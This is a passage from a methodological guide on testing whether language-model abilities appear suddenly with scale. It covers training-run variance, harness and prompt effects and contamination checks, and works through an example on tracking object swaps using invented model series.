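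Random variation in which runs succeed could also explain U-shaped curves like the one Wu and Lo found. In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks became wider because the share of successful runs did the same, even though accuracy within the successful runs kept improving. A benchmark builder who sees scores fall with size should therefore check whether the larger models do slightly worse in every run or fail completely in some.

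Extra training runs are most useful at the two sizes on either side of the jump. But a few failures at the smaller size prove little. If five runs all fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 45% (the 95% upper limit, 1 − .05^(1/5)). With ten failures the limit is 26%, and with 20 it is 14%. The addition plan has one run at each size, so it can establish a sudden difference between two particular models but can't show that addition requires a certain amount of compute.

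### When the ability appears within a run

Public checkpoints can show how an ability developed during training. Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models with ten training runs available at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. All ten runs learned it at the two largest sizes, while some smaller models never did. The training step at which this happened varied between runs, but larger models learned the task earlier on average. A jump between two finished models can therefore mean that one learned the task just before training ended and the other needed more training.

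The checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so a sudden change here means a change within about 0.7% of training. To find it, Baherwani and colleagues tested the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. It works only if a model keeps the ability once it has it, which they confirmed for their tasks.

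The researchers also looked for a cause inside the models. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens a model uses at each point. The researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the change into the one just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the jump reflected a particular change in the model. The main experiments used one prompt per task, although the researchers report that the findings also held with several. It is unknown whether the same explanation applies to broad skills in much larger models.

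Experiments on artificial tasks show why a smooth average doesn't rule out sudden learning. In one task, a network had to learn 16 rules, each for a different output position. It learned individual rules abruptly, in an order that varied between runs. On a benchmark that covers hundreds of small skills, the average could rise smoothly even if every skill appeared suddenly. Builders who suspect this should plot groups of nearly identical items separately.

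The date of a jump also depends on the rule used to measure it. Suppose skill A scores 0, 25, 30, 35 and 40% at five checkpoints, and skill B scores 0, 5, 10, 60 and 90%. A passes 20% first, but only B passes 50%, and B has the larger area under its curve. The choice of rule could therefore change whether component skills seem to appear before the skills that combine them.

Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, found this kind of problem in published training records for four models from three open families. Liu and others had earlier used the records to argue that models acquire skills in a common order. In a simple comparison, pairs linking a combined skill to one of its components kept the same order across models more often than unlinked pairs did. Wang then compared linked and unlinked pairs that shared the same combined skill. The difference in agreement became −0.068 when skills were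 dated by their largest rise and +0.029 when they were dated by the area under the curve. Both uncertainty ranges included zero.

Wang's reanalysis, a single-author preprint, examines the order in which skills appear and doesn't test whether any particular jump is real. Still, it gives the benchmark builder a good reason to choose in advance the rule for dating when a skill appears, and to repeat the analysis with another rule.

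### Checking the test conditions

Changing the harness, the software and prompts through which a model takes the test, can affect scores more than switching to a new model. On a long task, for example, one harness may keep a summary of the earlier steps while another drops the oldest text.

A score from a harness with extra features is useful to a customer who will run the model with those features, but it can't go on the same curve as scores from a plainer harness.

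To separate the model from the harness, the builder can test both neighbouring models under both harnesses. The next table gives invented results.

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 15% | 52% |
| Newer model | 21% | 60% |

If the older model's published score came from the old harness and the newer model's from the new one, the plot would show a rise of 45 points. When both models run on the same harness, the difference is 6 or 8 points, depending on the harness. Sometimes only the stronger model can use a new tool, so the rise is large under one harness and small under the other. The claim then has to be stated with the harness, for example "can add eight-digit numbers when allowed to check its work".

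A jump can also depend on how the prompt is worded. To check this, a builder can write three versions of the instructions before the main run, with the same content but different wording, and test the models on both sides of the jump with all three. If the weaker model scores 5%, 8% and 55%, it already had the ability and the original prompt failed to elicit it. Choosing the best prompt separately for each model is also defensible if the builder tries the same number of prompts on every model. Otherwise, the models that get more tries will look better.

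The simplest check for leaked items is to compare scores on old items with scores on new ones of the same difficulty. Suppose one model scores 45% on the published sums and 43% on new ones, and the next model scores 85% and 48%. The improvement is 40 points on the published sums but only 5 on the new ones, so the second model was probably trained on many of the old answers. The builder can make new versions of handwritten problems by changing the numbers or names, but should check that the changes don't make the problems easier. A small gap between old and new items doesn't prove that nothing leaked, because a model may have learned from close copies of both.

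Practice with the task format is harder to detect because it leaves no copied answers behind. The Qwen2.5 experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows how much this practice can matter. If the models are open, the builder can give each one the same short training on the format with unrelated content, such as copying a number onto the last line for the addition test. If the weaker model then catches up, it already had the ability and lacked only practice with the format. Training on actual sums would be a poor check because it could teach the model to add.

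### When only a few closed models are available

Outsiders can usually send prompts to a commercial model but can't retrain it or see its checkpoints. They can still rescore its answers, add items where models score zero, split the results into tiers and test the component skills. They can also run every model under the same harness, use new items and repeat the plot with a second capability index. These checks can identify many false jumps. Outsiders should run them all within a short period, because providers change and withdraw models.

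Repeated sampling can't replace repeated training. Asking one model for 50 answers to the same sum shows how much its answers vary, but all 50 come from the same training run. If several model families from different developers show a jump at about the same point on a capability index, one lucky seed is a less likely explanation, although the developers may have added similar training data at about the same time.

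When a model is no longer available, the builder can look for other published scores on the same task, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with BIG-Bench, but can't check the prompt or produce new answers. The claim should therefore stay close to the data. The builder can fairly say that "this model solved 58% of the sums and its predecessor solved 3%", but claiming that "addition emerges at this scale" would require several sizes of model trained in the same way, and preferably more than one run of each.

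### From results to conclusions

More than one row of this table can apply to the same jump.

| Pattern of results | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Whole-item scores jump, but partial-credit scores on the same answers climb steadily | Complete success became common suddenly; the underlying steps improved gradually |
| Weak models score zero, but larger tests show low and rising success rates | The zeros came from too few items; the ability was already present at a low rate |
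| Both scores jump, and so does a component or format score | The component or format may explain the jump; the claim about the main ability is undecided |
| The average is flat while easy and hard items move in opposite directions | The flat average hid changes, provided the trends persist when other models or human results set the difficulty |
| The jump appears against parameters but not against compute or loss | Model spacing or training differences probably explain it |
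| Runs of the same size form two clusters, and the higher one grows with size | Individual models gain the ability suddenly, but the chance of gaining it may rise gradually |
| The jump disappears under a common harness or on new items | The test conditions or leaked answers caused it |
| Both scores jump within a tier, and the jump survives the checks on format, prompts, harness and leaks, with one run per model | These particular models differ suddenly in the ability; the role of scale is unproven |
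| The jump also survives closer spacing, another scale and repeated training runs | There is strong evidence for a sudden change with scale in this family, under these training methods |
| Scores rise steadily across closely spaced models under every rule | There is no sign of a jump in this range; larger models remain untested |

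## A worked example: tracking objects through a series of swaps

Five people each hold an object. Pairs of them swap objects, and a model has to say who holds what after each swap. A short program can calculate every arrangement, so the builder can score the intermediate lines of an answer as well as the last one. The two series of models that take this test are invented, so the reader knows their true success rates and can see what each score measures or misses.

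Using five objects makes the task demanding. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) explains that many other tracking problems, such as evaluating logical expressions, reduce to following rearrangements of five or more objects.

### The definition and one item

| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| Input | Five named people, the object each one holds, and k swaps between random pairs, in one English prompt |
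| Required output | One line per swap that repeats the swap and lists what all five people hold, then a final line with the same list |
| Allowed help | Three worked examples with other names and objects; no code, tools or hidden reasoning |
| Range of cases | k = 2, 6 or 16, with random starting arrangements |
| What must not suffice | Repeating the starting arrangement, copying the previous line, or getting only the format right |

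The definition has to mention the written lines because models' ability to do the task depends on them. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) gave 25 open models a very similar test with four boxes and 2 to 24 swaps. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B got almost every final arrangement right when it wrote out the steps. When the models had to answer directly, even the capable ones did no better than chance on four or more swaps.

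The format matters too. In Xin's pilots with five unlabelled boxes, small models got almost no steps right, so the final version labelled the boxes and had the models restate each swap. The sample item below, with k = 6, does the same with people's names.

> Ana holds the key, Ben the cup, Chloe the hat, Dev the map and Eva the pen. They swap objects in this order: 1. Ana and Dev. 2. Ben and Eva. 3. Chloe and Dev. 4. Ana and Ben. 5. Dev and Eva. 6. Ana and Chloe. After each swap, write its number, the two people who swapped, and what each of the five people now holds. Then write "Final:" and what each person holds at the end.

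| After swap | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | key | cup | hat | map | pen |
| 1 (Ana, Dev) | map | cup | hat | key | pen |
| 2 (Ben, Eva) | map | pen | hat | key | cup |
| 3 (Chloe, Dev) | map | pen | key | hat | cup |
| 4 (Ana, Ben) | pen | map | key | hat | cup |
| 5 (Dev, Eva) | pen | map | key | cup | hat |
| 6 (Ana, Chloe) | key | map | pen | cup | hat |

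### A series that improves gradually

The easy tier has two swaps, the medium tier six and the hard tier sixteen. The tiers differ only in how many times the model must apply the same skill. Suppose a model makes each swap correctly with probability q until its first error, then guesses at random. Its chance of getting a whole item with k swaps right is then q^k, because the probabilities compound as they do for the digits of a sum.

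*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives a formula that helps to place the tiers. A model still succeeds half the time at ln(0.5)/ln(q) steps. For five models with q = .50, .70, .85, .95 and .99, that is about 1, 2, 4, 14 and 69 swaps. Tiers of 2, 6 and 16 swaps therefore cover the range in which the middle three models start to fail.

| Gradual series | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
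|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-swap success, q | .50 | .70 | .85 | .95 | .99 |
| Easy tier, q^2 | .25 | .49 | .72 | .90 | .98 |
| Medium tier, q^6 | .02 | .12 | .38 | .74 | .94 |
| Hard tier, q^16 | .00 | .003 | .07 | .44 | .85 |

Model 1 makes 50% of its swaps correctly and model 2 makes 70%, but someone who saw only the hard tier would conclude that neither can track swaps at all.

The next table compares two partial-credit scores with the binary score on the hard tier.

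| Score at k = 16 | Formula | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five final holders right | q^k | .00 | .003 | .07 | .44 | .85 |
| Share of final holders right | .2 + .8q^k | .20 | .20 | .26 | .55 | .88 |
| Share of the 16 arrangements right | q(1 − q^k)/(k(1 − q)) | .06 | .15 | .33 | .66 | .92 |

The formula for final holders covers two cases. A model that makes no mistake gets all five right, and one that ends up guessing gets one in five right on average. The formula for arrangements averages the chance of still being right after each swap, which is q after one swap, q² after two, and so on. Both partial scores are linear, but only the share of arrangements shows that model 2 is better than model 1.

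The share of final holders named correctly stays flat because both weak models have almost always lost track by the sixteenth swap. Model 1 gets about 1 of the 16 arrangements right and model 2 gets about 2.3, so they differ only in the first few lines. Partial credit smooths a jump only if it rewards the steps where models improve.

This result assumes that models guess after an error. Suppose instead that a model's only mistake is to skip a swap occasionally, and that it carries on correctly from the wrong arrangement. One skipped swap leaves two people with the wrong objects, so the model still gets three of the five final holders right. The expected share of correct holders becomes .2 + .8((1 + q)/2)^k, which gives a much smoother curve, with values of .21, .26, .43, .73 and .94 for the five models.

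As real models improve, they seem to resemble the second case more. When Xin replaced one arrangement in a model's working with a wrong one, the two versions of Qwen3-14B continued consistently from the wrong arrangement at least 97% of the time. The smallest Qwen3 models did so less than a fifth of the time. No model returned to the true sequence in more than 6% of cases. A builder can't tell in advance which assumption will fit, so crediting whole arrangements is safer.

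Xin's results for the Qwen3 models before post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) show the same contrast between final and intermediate scores.

| Qwen3 base model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final arrangement right after 24 swaps | .06 | .03 | .84 | .85 | .98 |
| Every step right up to a chosen swap, all lengths | .22 | .53 | .97 | .98 | 1.00 |

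Chance accuracy on the final arrangement is .04, so by that measure the two smallest models seem equally incapable and the 4-billion-parameter model seems to gain the ability at once. The step score, however, improves by 31 points between the two smallest models. It covers items of every length, including short ones, so the two rows don't score exactly the same items. Model size also doesn't fully explain the results, because the post-trained 1.7-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of .45 after 24 swaps.

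### Repeating the starting arrangement

A model can score points on this test by ignoring the swaps and repeating the starting arrangement. With two swaps, it gets 40% of the final holders right on average. It gets the whole arrangement right in 10% of items, because there are ten possible pairs and the second swap undoes the first whenever it picks the same pair. Model 1 also gets 40% of final holders right on the easy tier (.2 + .8 × .25), so this score doesn't distinguish a model that gets half its swaps right from one that ignores them.

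The problem shrinks as the number of swaps grows. With six swaps, the shortcut correctly identifies 21% of final holders and gets every holder right in 2.1% of items. With sixteen, the figures are 20% and 1.7%.

Such a shortcut has misled researchers before. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) re-examined an experiment in which a classifier predicted the contents of seven beakers from a model's internal activity. The classifier was right about three-quarters of the time, but 62.7% of the beaker states were unchanged from the start, and others could be inferred from a single instruction, such as one to drain the beaker. On the remaining cases, about an eighth of the total, it was right only 3.1% of the time. In Kim and Schuster's own test, which used boxes, Google's Flan-T5 models mostly repeated the boxes' starting contents.

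The fix is to score only the people whose object has changed. In the sample item, Ana ends with the key she started with, so she is not scored. A model that repeats the starting assignment then gets no credit, instead of credit for one holder in five. The builder also has to discard items in which everyone ends with the object they started with. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, made a similar fix to a task about people standing in a line. Going from three people to five had not made that task harder, possibly because more of the questions concerned people whose relative position hadn't changed. They then asked only about pairs whose relative position had changed.

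Scoring only the people whose objects changed does not penalize a model for moving an object that should have stayed put. The binary score still covers all five people, so it detects that error. Another option is to use an odd number of swaps, which can never restore the starting arrangement.

Scoring each holder separately would also reward copying on the intermediate lines. Each swap affects only two people, so a model that copies the previous correct line gets three of the five holders right without tracking the swap. The diagnostic score therefore gives credit only when the whole arrangement is correct. Under that rule, repeating the starting arrangement on every line earns about 1.5% at k = 16.

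### When the tiers rise in turn and when they rise together

The second invented series barely improves over its first three models, and then q leaps from .50 to .95.

| Leap series | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-swap success, q | .46 | .48 | .50 | .95 | .96 |
| Easy tier | .21 | .23 | .25 | .90 | .92 |
| Medium tier | .01 | .01 | .02 | .74 | .78 |
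| Hard tier | .00 | .00 | .00 | .44 | .52 |
| Share of arrangements right, k = 16 | .05 | .06 | .06 | .66 | .72 |

On the hard tier alone, the two series look similar up to a point, since both have models near zero followed by one at 44%. They differ more clearly when the other tiers are included. In the gradual series, the largest rise comes between models 1 and 2 on the easy tier, between models 3 and 4 on the medium tier, and between models 4 and 5 on the hard tier. In the leap series, the largest rise comes between models 3 and 4 on all three tiers and in the share of arrangements right.

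Scores on the tiers rise one after another when q climbs slowly, because tracking two swaps requires a much lower q than tracking sixteen. They rise together when q passes all the required levels between one model and the next. Missing models can have the same effect. If the gradual series contained only models 1 and 4, its scores would also rise together.

A changed prompt or leaked items can also raise scores on all the tiers at once, but the cause can often be identified from the scores before and after the rise. The table shows four kinds of model.

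| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks poorly (q = .50) | .25 | .02 | .00 |
| Tracks well (q = .95) | .90 | .74 | .44 |
| Tracks well, but follows the format only a quarter of the time | .23 | .18 | .11 |
| Tracks poorly, but has memorised 70% of the items | .78 | .70 | .70 |

A model that tracks poorly and a model that formats its answers poorly get almost the same score on the easy tier. On the hard tier, the first scores zero while the second still scores 11%. If a clearer prompt fixes the formatting, scores on all three tiers rise fourfold with no change in tracking. After a leak, scores hardly depend on the number of swaps. These patterns suggest a cause but don't prove it, because long answers give a model more chances to break the format, and a leak may affect only one tier.

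Wording can greatly affect scores. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes StateBench, which presents the same tracking problems in six formats. On its simplest problems, small models got nearly everything right in one format but were close to chance when the same problems involved spreadsheet cells. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that, in natural stories, the ability appears in far smaller models than earlier, more puzzle-like tests had suggested. A claim about when swap tracking emerges therefore applies only to the wording the builder used.

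Two control tests help separate these causes. The first uses items with no swaps, so the model only has to read the item and answer in the right format. In a version with three people, Rezaee and colleagues found that every model got these items right, including models that were close to guessing after three swaps. The second control follows StateBench and replaces each swap with a plain statement of the result, such as "Ana now holds the map and Dev holds the key". The number of people and updates stays the same, but the model no longer has to work out what each swap does. If a model also fails this control, the length or the format is causing the difficulty.

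The hard tier would probably be too easy for the leading models tested in StateBench. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well when each update simply stated a new value. On problems with swaps, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, but the hard tier's sixteen swaps take up only a few hundred. Testing a series of leading models requires the same design with hundreds or thousands of swaps.

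### Trial counts, scores and verdicts

The easy and medium tiers get 200 items each, which gives error bars of at most 7 points either way. The hard tier gets 1,000 because the main claim depends on it. With 400 items, there would be about a 7% chance that sampling error pushes the leap series' measured rise below the 40 points required for a jump. With 1,000 items, the chance is about 1%. *PAR* (2026), which tests models on swaps among five boxes, uses 1,024 sequences per length and also counts a sequence as correct only if all five boxes are right.

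More items would not help much with the weakest models. With 120 possible arrangements, a model that guesses gets about 8 of the 1,000 hard items right by luck. Li and colleagues found that some models learn to tell whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the arrangements and raises the number of lucky answers to about 17. Model 2 of the gradual series would get only about 3 items right through tracking, too few to distinguish from lucky guesses.

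To solve this problem, the builder uses the written lines to count the swaps each model gets right before its first error, then divides by the number it attempted, including the one it got wrong. For 1,000 hard items, this gives .50 ± .02 for model 1 and .70 ± .02 for model 2.

The builder should also calculate this rate separately for early and late swaps. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total and found that accuracy on each step fell as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made models more likely to make new ones. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering. If q falls during an item, a forecast for the hard tier based on the easy tier will be too high.

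The primary score is the share of hard items with all five final holders right, because a list that mixes people up is useless to anyone who needs it. The diagnostic score is the share of the 16 arrangements that are right in the same answers. As in the addition plan, a jump is a rise of at least 40 points that is also at least four times the largest earlier rise.

In the gradual series, the hard-tier score rises by 0.3, 7, 37 and 41 points. The last rise is large enough for a jump, but it doesn't count as one because it is only 1.1 times the rise before it. The scores go from below 10% to above 80% without a jump, which refutes the claim that the ability to track sixteen swaps appears suddenly in this series.

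In the leap series, the hard tier rises by 44 points after two very small rises, so it meets the rule. The diagnostic score rises by 60 points between the same two models, so the binary score did not create the jump. If the jump also survives new items, other prompts and the control tests, the builder can say that model 4 tracks swaps far better than model 3. One training run per model is too few to show that scale caused the difference. Li and colleagues trained models to follow rearrangements and found that the method a model learned varied from run to run, sometimes with a large effect on performance on long sequences.
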